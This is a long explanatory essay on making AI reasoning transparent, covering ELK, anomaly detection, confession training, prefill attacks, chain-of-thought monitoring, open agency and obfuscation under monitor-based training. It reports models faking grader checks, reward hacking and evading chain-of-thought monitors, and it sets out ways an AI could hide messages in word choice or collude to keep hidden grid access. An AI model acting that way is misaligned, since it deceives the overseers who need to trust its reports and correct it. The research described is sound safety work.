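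The builder can also *check consistency* by comparing the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a human. But a dishonest reporter could learn to give whatever set of answers passes the checks. Christiano and colleagues say their argument that this could happen is far from watertight, and they think some set of checks might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

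ARC later ran a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a simulator's answers would be too uniform. A simulator could get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different believable story each time.

These counterexamples show only that the fixes could fail. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and some researchers expect reporters trained on easy questions to be honest about hard ones. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The grid operator might settle for less than a worst-case guarantee, but would need some evidence about whether training had produced an honest reporter or a human simulator.

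### The right result for the wrong reason

ARC's next idea, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), doesn't require a reporter. It begins with a set of trusted cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers would find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, for why the predictor expects to see a diamond in those cases, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan. If it doesn't, they would flag the plan, even if they didn't know what was wrong with it.

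A video of a diamond normally shows a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now the reason is that the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Similarly, readings of the grid's frequency normally stay level because supply matches demand. A detector of this kind should flag a plan in which the readings stay level because the software overwrites them.

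More formally, let *f*(x) measure some feature of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new case x*, the detector would measure how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its normal way or a familiar-looking one in an entirely new way.

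It is hard to say which new reasons should count as suspicious. If a storm unlike any in the trusted cases hits the grid, the AI may keep the power on by a sound method it has never used before, and the detector would raise a false alarm. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a former colleague's critique, an ARC researcher named false alarms among the biggest objections. The detector might also miss a scheming AI. If the AI behaved well in the trusted cases only to gain power later, it would have the same underlying reason when it betrayed the operator, so the detector might find nothing new.

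Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried the idea on small models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with names from Alice's group. The researchers then tested them on hard questions from both groups, using names the detectors hadn't seen.

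One simple detector calculates the average activations on trusted questions and how much they usually vary, then measures how far a new case lies outside that range. Johnston and colleagues report each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random Bob question a higher score than a random Alice question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The simple detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two. It did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, which is encouraging because the operator also wants to spot good-looking results reached in the wrong way.

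The averages combine tasks with very different results. On arithmetic, the mean across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to treat the two groups differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone uses them for high-stakes decisions.

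The theory is also unfinished. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher there writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on explaining why networks behave as they do. Its narrower goal since 2025, described in *Competing with sampling*, is to learn more about a network's outputs from its weights than one could by running it on random inputs. For example, if an AI misbehaves on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a calculation from the weights could in principle estimate the risk without observing a failure.

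ARC can already do this kind of calculation for the average output of simple networks with random weights. Training adds structure that these calculations don't account for, and that structure might be too well hidden in a finished network for anyone to extract. ARC therefore hopes to record the structure as it forms during training.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but that finding those explanations is probably not practical. He sees the work as a backup in case more conventional methods fail, so the grid operator can't rely on it yet.

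### Confessions

A simpler approach is to ask the AI what it did wrong and reward it for telling the truth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a *confession*, a separate report on its last answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

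Scoring the confession separately from the action removes the flaw in rewarding explanations. An AI that copied a picture keeps the 8 points for its action and earns 2 more for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model collect a reward for turning itself in while keeping what it gained by misbehaving.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences anyway to fool the grader. It said in its confession that the counts were wrong.

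OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all runs, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of runs, for example, it would have hidden or overlooked more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI says nearly all the misses came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

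In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model using the same weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to cheat on the answers, so their scores rose with the weak judge but fell with a stronger evaluator. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI explains this by arguing that telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. It calls the work a proof of concept because the experiments used relatively little computing power and data.

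### Getting a model to give away a secret

A model may still reveal knowledge that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three sets of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Two sets had the same kinds of secret as the models in the activation-oracle tests, a hidden word or coded instructions. The third set answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

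The best methods used only text. In a *prefill attack*, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, although the auditor had five guesses at the instructions, and a random guess at the gender had a 50% chance of being right. They did much worse on the secret word because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

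White-box methods helped with the same two kinds of secret, but less. A model can refuse a question without thinking about the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. When the models were answering ordinary requests, and so using what they knew, information from their activations clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The grid operator would therefore do better to read the activations while the AI is designing the software than while it is answering questions about the software.

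In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues found white-box methods far more effective at uncovering the secret word. They traced this to the narrow training data, which biased the activations towards the secret. The advantage disappeared after they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

### When nobody can check the answer

Every success in these experiments relied on someone knowing the truth. Anyone can count the words in a letter, and Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets themselves. But the operator wants an answer about eleven million lines of code, and neither people nor the judge can check that answer.

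In such a case, the confession that earns the most reward is the one the judge finds most convincing. This is the human-simulator problem with a judge in place of the human. OpenAI's hope that the truth is easier to tell than a convincing lie closely resembles ARC's idea of penalising computing time, and both depend on the lie being hard to produce. An AI that has already described a hidden routine as a diagnostic tool in the documentation and the tests can repeat that story with little effort. The weak-judge experiment is still evidence for OpenAI's view, because the model could probably have fooled that judge but told the truth instead. However, OpenAI knew that the model was telling the truth only because a stronger evaluator could check.

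Training doesn't penalize a confession, but an operator who reads that the software contains a hidden routine will cancel the handover. That makes no difference to an AI that cares only about its score, but an AI that wants to keep its access to the grid has a reason to lie when the answer matters.

Prefill attacks don't depend on the AI's willingness to confess, but they are unreliable when the AI has nothing to hide. If the operator makes the AI complete the sentence "The real purpose of this routine is", it will write something plausible whether or not the routine has a hidden purpose. In the experiments, the auditor knew there was a secret and roughly what kind. An operator without that knowledge can't easily tell whether the AI is revealing a hidden purpose or making one up.

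Reading activations avoids training a reporter to please anyone, but inspectors still have to tell "true" from "true according to smart humans", a difficulty Marks raised. If they find "access ends at handover" in the AI's activations, they must determine whether the AI believes it or only expects its reviewers to believe it.

An AI's admissions about its plan are much more useful than its denials. If the AI admits that a certain port stays open, an engineer can check that port without understanding the rest of the software, whereas a claim that it left nothing open gives the engineer no particular place to look.

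## Can an agent be built so that its reasoning is open to view?

With the methods covered so far, such as probes and confessions, researchers start with a finished model and try to find out what it is thinking. Developers could instead design an agent whose reasoning people can follow from the start. In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three routes to transparency. *Interpretability* is the attempt to make trained networks less opaque, for example with sparse autoencoders. *Open agency* leaves the networks opaque but assembles them into an agent whose workings are visible from outside. A *new paradigm* would replace trained networks with some other kind of AI, which people would understand because they had designed it.

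Carlsmith considers the chain of thought the main current example of open agency. He compares such an agent to a corporation, where an investigator can't see into employees' brains but can read the memos in which they make and justify plans. Reading the memos helps only if they reflect what drives the corporation's decisions, and most of the designs below are attempts to ensure this.

### Making a model think out loud

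In 2022, when researchers still used prompts to get models to reason step by step, Tamera Lanham proposed *externalised reasoning oversight*. Developers would force a model to write out its reasoning, and they would oversee that reasoning as well as the result. Automated tools would scan the text before the model acted and block the action if they found, for example, a plan to deceive someone. Laboratories now do something similar. But Lanham also wanted tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, and models designed to pass them.

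Such tests are possible because researchers can edit a chain of thought as well as read it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three. If a model still gets the right answer after researchers delete its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning. If it succeeds with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning, it was doing the work in its activations while it wrote. And if paraphrasing the reasoning makes it fail, the original wording carried information that a reader would miss.

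*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Passing every test on turbine physics would therefore be little evidence about how the grid AI makes its other decisions.

Lanham suggested giving models fewer layers so that they would depend more on their text. With 25 layers instead of 100, a model would have to write four times as many tokens to take the same number of sequential steps, and an inspector would see its intermediate results four times as often. Lanham hoped that the extra writing would make up for the lost depth, and acknowledged that the design couldn't compete if it didn't.

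Lanham also suggested training a second network to guess a model's final answer from the model's activations while it is still reasoning, and training the model to make those guesses fail. A model that settles on its answer first and then writes a justification would do badly. But the model might learn to hide its conclusion from that particular network instead of waiting to reach one, and Lanham called the idea far from a complete solution.

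*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes a more flexible version of the shallow model that can stop at an early layer when it doesn't need the rest. A setting controls how strongly the design pushes reasoning into text, so the grid operator could turn it up and a company that wants quick answers could turn it down. Skipping layers also saves computation, so the researchers expect a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers would gain by adopting the safer design. They hope this will stop designs that reason in activations from displacing those that reason in text.

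### Separating the thinker from the presenter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, has proposed dividing the work between two models so that training on answers doesn't affect the reasoning. A *reasoner* writes the chain of thought, and developers reward it only for results. A *presenter* reads the reasoning and writes what the user sees, and developers train only the presenter to be tactful. Because the two models have separate weights, this training can't carry over to the reasoner.

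This should take at most about twice the computing power of a single model. In the crudest version, both models run for every token, and the system keeps the output of whichever one is supposed to be writing. It also needs enough memory for two sets of weights. The extra computing power and memory would be easy to justify for a national grid.

The operator would get the reasoner's unpolished text and could compare it with the documentation the presenter wrote, so a false label on a routine would stand out. But the design only removes a pressure that training puts on the reasoner. A reasoner that knows about the monitor and has something to hide still has its own motive to write carefully.

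The reasoner could also hide information in its choice of words. Suppose it can begin each sentence in two equally natural ways, and uses one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The message "keep port 4471 open after handover" has 34 characters, or 272 bits at eight bits each, so 272 innocent-looking sentences about turbines could carry it, and the reasoner could read it back later. Kokotajlo proposes having a third model paraphrase the text every paragraph or so and showing the reasoner only the paraphrase, which scrambles any code that depends on wording.

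There is some evidence that models don't use such codes, at least when they have no reason to. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model reword them. He then trained the underlying base model on either the originals or the rewordings, and its accuracy was nearly the same. Roger estimated that hidden codes could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

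Paraphrasing while the model is still thinking is harder. In an informal trial it lowered performance, which could mean that the wording carried useful information or that the interruptions disrupted the model's reasoning. Disruption is a likely explanation, because telling the model to split its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing them, cut its accuracy by 7%. Training the model to work with a paraphraser might prevent this loss.

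A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves any code built on meaning. The reasoner could signal a 1 by discussing the northern substations before the southern ones, and the paraphraser would keep that order. Roger also worries about such codes, though he guesses that current models use them as little as they use codes based on wording.

### An agency instead of an agent

Eric Drexler of Oxford University takes the corporate analogy much further. In 2023 he argued that the usual picture of advanced AI, a single agent that has goals, makes plans in private and carries them out, is the wrong model for large tasks. In his *open agency*, several AI systems propose plans in response to a prompt, and people discard most of them. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors report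 the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler divides up roles but does not limit intelligence, so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them.

The grid operator would send its requirements to planning models from several developers and might receive thirty proposals. Critics would look for faults in them, coding models would write modules for the winning plan, and testers would check the modules. The substations would switch over one at a time, with a review after each.

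Dividing the work among modules makes it harder to slip in the routine that keeps access to the grid. A single agent can devise, write and document that routine without telling anyone. With separate modules, a planner has to put the routine in the plan to get it built, and critics can then ask what it is for. A coding model could add it on its own, but it may never learn how the other modules work or get to use the access. The discarded proposals are also useful for comparison. If twenty-eight of the thirty proposals work without a permanent remote connection, there is reason to question the two that include one.

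But opacity comes back in three places, the first of which is inside the components. Each planner is still a trained network, so the operator can read its proposal without knowing why it made it. In a published exchange with Drexler, a critic predicts that if a system is split into services, either the parts will be too weak to matter or one of them will be intelligent enough to contain the whole alignment problem. A planner that can invent new control methods for a national grid is probably an example of the second case.

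Drexler replies that he never assumed the parts would be weak. He argues that people can readily prevent even superintelligent systems from colluding, in which case a badly motivated planner would still face critics that don't share its motives. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* answers that collusion is possible, though not guaranteed, so people might get only one chance to deploy an open agency, just as with a single agent. The reader also points out that developers could give a single agent a budget and a deadline.

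Carlsmith mentions that components could also pass secrets to each other through codes hidden in text or information concealed in a shared memory. He adds that they could coordinate without exchanging anything, by working out how the others are likely to reason. For example, a coding model might leave a port open because it expects another copy of itself to find the port and use it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in got around OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart, though they wrote to each other in plain English. Agents that must communicate to conspire produce messages that a monitor can intercept, whereas a single agent may not.

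The last place is in concepts that people lack. Drexler observes that a plan has to make sense to the systems that carry it out, and that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". The caveats matter a great deal here because no engineer has seen these control methods before. Even a planner with no intention of hiding anything could specify them in terms that only the coding models understand. Drexler recommends treating a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. That is a sound rule, but it might force the operator to reject the design that cuts losses by a fifth and accept a worse one that its engineers can follow.

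Carlsmith suggests two ways to make the parts safer. Developers can build the agency from models too limited to plot. For example, one might trust a company staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4 if every memo were readable. Or developers can use stronger models and control the text they exchange, by paraphrasing it, checking that editing it changes the models' behaviour, and blocking every other way for them to communicate. The grid operator probably needs the stronger models, so it would have to rely on these controls.

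### Networks built to be readable

Developers can also make the components themselves easier to understand by training networks under rules that keep them simple. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes it very hard to trace a decision through them. Gao and colleagues forced almost all the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For a given task, they then removed every part the model didn't need and studied what remained, which they call a *circuit*.

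One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. An early layer combines the incoming signals into two neurons. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other shows whether the mark is single or double.
2. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
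3. The model predicts a closing mark of that type.

A person can check these circuits the way an engineer checks a wiring diagram. With a sparse autoencoder, people have to guess at labels for the features from examples. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If an ordinary model could do the grid work for $1 million, a sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, if anyone could build one that large. The behaviour explained so far is also much simpler than engineering. A sparse model's circuit for choosing a control method might be much smaller than an ordinary model's and still be far too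 big for a person to follow. Gao and colleagues also reported early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which might be more practical than replacing them.

A second type of readable network has to pass its reasoning through concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, their network first estimates a list of things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then calculates the grade from that list alone. In symbols,

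x → c → y

where *x* is the image, *c* the list of concept scores and *y* the grade. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that score and watch the grade change. On X-rays and on photographs of birds, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

The score for a named concept can carry hidden information. If the network scores bone spurs at 0.81 in some images and 0.83 in others, the final stage may use the difference as a signal for something unrelated to spurs. Later researchers have found leaks of this kind. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the hidden information but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

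The bigger problem for the grid is drawing up the list of concepts. Engineers could name voltage, line load and turbine temperature, but nobody can name the concepts behind a method that hasn't been invented yet. The designers could add some unnamed concepts to allow for new ideas, but the network could also use these to represent an unsanctioned subgoal. Without them, the network can only represent the grid in terms engineers already use.

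### Starting from a different kind of AI

Conjecture, a London company, has proposed accepting that limit on purpose. Its co-founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, set out its *cognitive emulation* programme in 2023. Developers would build systems that reason as people do, in steps a person could have taken, and would keep them from developing abilities that nobody can explain. People could then trust such a system about as much as they trust a competent person, and for the same reasons. It would still be useful because it could work faster than people and never get tired.

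A cognitive emulation of a grid engineer would produce a design with a justification for every choice, in terms another engineer could check. Nobody could read the whole design, but engineers could understand any page of it, so they could learn something from a sample. A sample could still miss a single hidden routine. Checking 1,000 lines chosen at random from eleven million would miss a 200-line routine about 98% of the time. The design also could not use leaps that no person could make, though this may be a smaller loss than it sounds, since people reached quantum mechanics in steps that other people could follow. Building the system is the harder problem, because the most capable AI now comes from training large networks that develop their own methods.

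Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of those networks, would remove the goals instead. He and his colleagues described a *Scientist AI* in 2025, and he founded a nonprofit called LawZero the same year to develop it. The system would have no aims and take no actions. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Instead of relying on the best theory, it would average over all the plausible ones:

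P(harm | plan, data) = Σ P(harm | plan, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories of the grid fit the evidence. The more likely one has a probability of 90%, and under it the plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a national blackout. Under the other theory, the chance is 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report about a twentieth of that risk. Bengio's team suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. The grid operator could have an ordinary agent write the software and a Scientist AI assess it.

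This design is also relevant to the vault and diamond problem. A Scientist AI should treat a person's statement as an event to explain, not as a fact, so "the camera shows a diamond" and "there is a diamond" would be separate claims with separate probabilities. If training gave it that structure, the owner could ask about the diamond itself, but would still have to rule out that the AI's answer to "there is a diamond" came from a human simulator.

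If an operator keeps asking a system without goals which action would most probably achieve some result, and then takes that action, the operator and the system together amount to an agent. The Scientist AI itself would have no motive to mislead, which is a gain, but the plans it helped to find could be as hard to understand as any others.

Carlsmith puts ideas that abandon trained networks in the new-paradigm group. He sums up the mood as "make AI good-old-fashioned again", a reference to the field's early decades, when programmers wrote an AI's rules by hand and so understood them from the start. He thinks this is by far the most speculative route, because no alternative comes close to matching trained networks. But he notes that developers wouldn't need one yet. They could use trained networks to build roughly human-level AI, have those systems look for a more transparent method, and switch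 to it before anyone builds a superintelligence. For now this is a hope, and it gives little guidance to anyone running a grid.

### Does competition favour opaque designs?

All these designs restrict how an AI can think, and an AI without the restriction may perform better. Carlsmith expects that developers could reach a given level of ability faster and more cheaply if they didn't insist on readable reasoning, trained the whole system at once, and let its parts share an opaque memory. His best guess is that open agency will eventually be at a significant disadvantage, which will grow as more of the important thinking has to happen in the readable parts.

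In *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, an imaginary researcher says that human-readable text surely isn't the most efficient way to express thoughts. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 activations, at 16 bits each, can hold 80,000 bits. A network that could pass such lists to itself would have far more information to work with at each step, but its reasoning would no longer be in text that people could read.

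AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, dramatises the choice. An American company discovers that its best model, which thinks in an unreadable internal language, is working against it. The company replaces it with a model that has to think in English. People can see the new model's plotting, so it is trapped, but it speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for its predecessor. The company loses its lead over a Chinese rival. These numbers are guesses, but if the real slowdown were close to that large, few companies would accept it voluntarily.

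So far, though, competition has favoured readable reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became the leading model on difficult problems because it wrote out a long chain of thought, and the rest of the industry followed. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains, writing out their reasoning made models more capable and moved more of their computation into plain language. Developers therefore got more transparency without having to sacrifice capability for it or even want it.

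Customers also have some reason to want open reasoning. In early 2025, one developer struggled with OpenAI's o3-mini, which kept failing at a simple part of a task and didn't show its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning, and the developer soon saw that the problem was a lack of room to write out all the steps. He switched to Claude because he could see what it was doing, not because he thought it was smarter. Carlsmith hopes that such commercial demand will push AI developers towards open designs.

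Still, the readability was a side effect. If a laboratory finds a design that reasons at length in its activations and gets better results, the same competition will favour that design, and customers who like to see the reasoning may not outweigh those who want the most capable model.

Some researchers would therefore not leave the choice to the market. At one workshop, a few participants argued for banning recurrent architectures, which can feed their activations back into themselves and so think indefinitely without writing anything. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would confine AI research to monitored data centres that keep every chain of thought, prompt and piece of code in a database open to inspection. Weights and activations would go in a separate database that nobody can view directly. This would stop developers from hiding what their models write, but it would help much less with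 a model that reasons without writing. The plan therefore works best if developers also keep to designs that need to write out their reasoning.

The grid operator isn't under competitive pressure and could easily afford to double its computing bill to run a separate reasoner and presenter. But it can't train its own frontier model, so it has to choose from what developers sell, and they design their models for customers who mostly have less to lose.

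## Why does training make an AI's reasoning harder to read?

Developers who find a model planning to deceive them can refuse its work, but they can also use the tool that found the plan to train the model out of such thoughts. In item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this makes the tool less reliable. When developers train against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Training reinforces both because both lower the detector's readings, which are the only signal it uses.

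Developers can't tell from the argument how much of each change they will get. Several groups have measured this since 2025, and the proportions vary a great deal with the details of training.

### Discarding a model or correcting it

In a hypothetical case, a fifth of training runs produce a schemer, a model that secretly pursues a goal of its own, and the rest produce honest models. The developer's detector catches 90% of schemers and wrongly flags 1% of honest models. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 produce schemers, of which 20 pass the detector, and 800 produce honest models, of which 792 pass. If the developer discards every flagged model, about 2.5% of the remaining models are schemers. A developer who needs only one model can train one at a time until one passes, and the chance that it is a schemer is still about 2.5%, however many attempts that takes.

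The developer might instead use the detector's verdict in training. The table is based on the assumption that this raises the detector's miss rate from 10% to 60%.

| What the developer does | Schemers in 1,000 runs | Schemers that pass | Honest models that pass | Share of schemers among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards flagged models and tries again | 200 | 20 | 792 | 2.5% |
| Trains against the detector, with no effect on the number of schemers | 200 | 120 | 792 | 13% |
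| Trains against the detector, which halves the number of schemers | 100 | 60 | 891 | 6% |

In the last row, training reformed half the schemers, but the result is still more than twice as risky as discarding. At a 60% miss rate, training would have to cut the number of schemers from 200 to below 40 to do better. The developer might not notice a problem, because the number of models the detector flags falls from 188 in 1,000 originally to 88 in the second row. This looks like progress, although there are as many schemers as before.

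Discarding the models a detector flags works better than training against the detector, because the detector then has no influence on what a model learns and its miss rate stays the same. If its output is used in training, every update pushes the model towards whatever lowers that output. A small change in how the model expresses its plan may do that just as well as giving up the plan.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case where 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models and a test gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If the developer discards the models that fail, half of those that pass are aligned. If the developer trains against the test and the test is easy to get around, the share is probably about 10%, the same as without a test. The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one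 sentence. This works fairly well on strangers stopped in the street, but not on people answering a poster that announces the sentence and a prize of a million pounds, because they will look up the translation.

Discarding models that fail also has limits. Only 18% of the models in that example would pass, so the developer would need five or six training runs on average to get one that does. If just 1% of models were aligned, and they were only twice as likely to pass as the others, discarding would raise the share to only 2%. One reader added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so if alignment is hard, the developer might discard models forever. Real developers also study their failures and adjust the next run, so the detector still has some influence on training. The essay replies that people already choose image classifiers in roughly this way, and that it causes far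 less trouble than training on the test directly.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

Most of this debate refers to an experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They gave a reasoning model coding tasks and scored its programs with tests, so it could earn a high score by solving the problem or by getting around the tests. Another model read the first model's chain of thought for plans to cheat, which are easier to recognise in words than in code.

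Baker and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that was lower when the monitor found its reasoning suspicious. They measured actual cheating separately and used that measure only for evaluation. The model's reasoning stopped setting off the monitor, but the model kept cheating. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, describe this as evidence that such a penalty can suppress the visible signs of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself.

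Training can make a model's reasoning harder to read if it penalizes reasoning that a monitor flags. Suppose a model gets 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags its reasoning. On a problem the model can solve one time in ten, honest work earns 0.1 points on average. Open cheating earns 1 − 1 = 0, so at first the penalty makes honesty the better choice. But cheating with reasoning that looks innocent earns the full point, so once the model happens to try it, training reinforces it.

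Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, recorded this sequence in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained to write programs. They showed the model two tests that its program had to pass and kept a third hidden, to catch programs that hard-coded the two expected answers. A monitor read the model's reasoning and lowered the reward if it found signs of cheating. The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and went back to cheating.

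Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when rewarding or penalising the chain of thought will do this, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*. They compare the reward for the reasoning with the reward for the result:

- The rewards are *in conflict* when the thoughts that lead to a high score are ones that the reward for reasoning discourages. A model that gets its best scores by cheating, and loses points for writing about cheating, can satisfy both rewards only by hiding what it does.
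- They are *orthogonal* when the reward for reasoning concerns something that makes no difference to the result. A developer might ask the grid AI to give every distance in metres.
- They are *aligned* when the reasoning that developers reward also helps to get the right result, as when they reward the grid AI for considering cold starts and the tests include cold starts.

Conflict is dangerous because, as Zhou and Tao say in describing the work, training can then preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. A developer can't always tell whether there is a conflict. A penalty for planning to cheat does little harm if the tests are impossible to cheat, but then the developer hardly needs it. If the tests have a weakness that nobody knows about, the same penalty creates a conflict.

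### Pressure that nobody meant to apply

Baker and colleagues recommended training only against monitors that check the output, not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even this can make the reasoning harder to read, in two ways.

Training a model to give safe-looking answers can make its reasoning harder to read in two ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned of the first, a spillover in which training answers to look safe makes the reasoning look safe too. The second arises because reasoning comes before the answer and influences it, and reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens everything the model wrote before the reward. If openly suspicious reasoning led to an unsafe-looking answer 60% of the time, and innocent reasoning did so 20% of the time, a penalty on unsafe-looking answers would fall on the suspicious reasoning three times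 as often. Training would therefore make that reasoning rarer.

The paper proposes a remedy for each mechanism and reports that these remedies improve on ordinary output training without a corresponding loss. Kokotajlo's proposal to separate the reasoner from the presenter is another possible defence.

Spillover may already affect commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He thinks the main cause is that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes reason in the answer, so training on answers also affects their reasoning. He expects this pressure mostly to make a model less inclined to think out loud, rather than reduce its need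 to. If he is right, a monitor would mainly lose the small admissions that reveal a model's character before it attempts anything serious.

Anwar and colleagues also found obfuscation when the developer penalised neither reasoning nor answers. They trained a model on difficult mathematics problems whose scoring mistakenly accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then answer with a negative number. In another task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The score depended only on whether Lean accepted the grammar, so the model could replace a difficult theorem with a trivial one. In both tasks, the monitor became much worse at detecting the cheating, even though its verdict had no effect on the reward. Adding the verdict to the reward made detection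 even worse.

The mathematics model's reasoning could become uninformative without any censoring. Its answer no longer depended on its written reasoning, so nothing in the reward kept that reasoning informative. Readers would have had trouble noticing the problem from the style. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge gave the reasoning in the Lean task 4.0 for readability but only about 1.0 for how completely it explained the answer.

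Obfuscation was easier in this experiment because hints in the mathematics prompt encouraged the model to try negative answers, and because the monitor had access to the reasoning but not the answer. A monitor with access to both could have detected that the reasoning worked carefully towards 42 but the answer was −7. The grid operator can't rely on that comparison, because making it would require judging the code.

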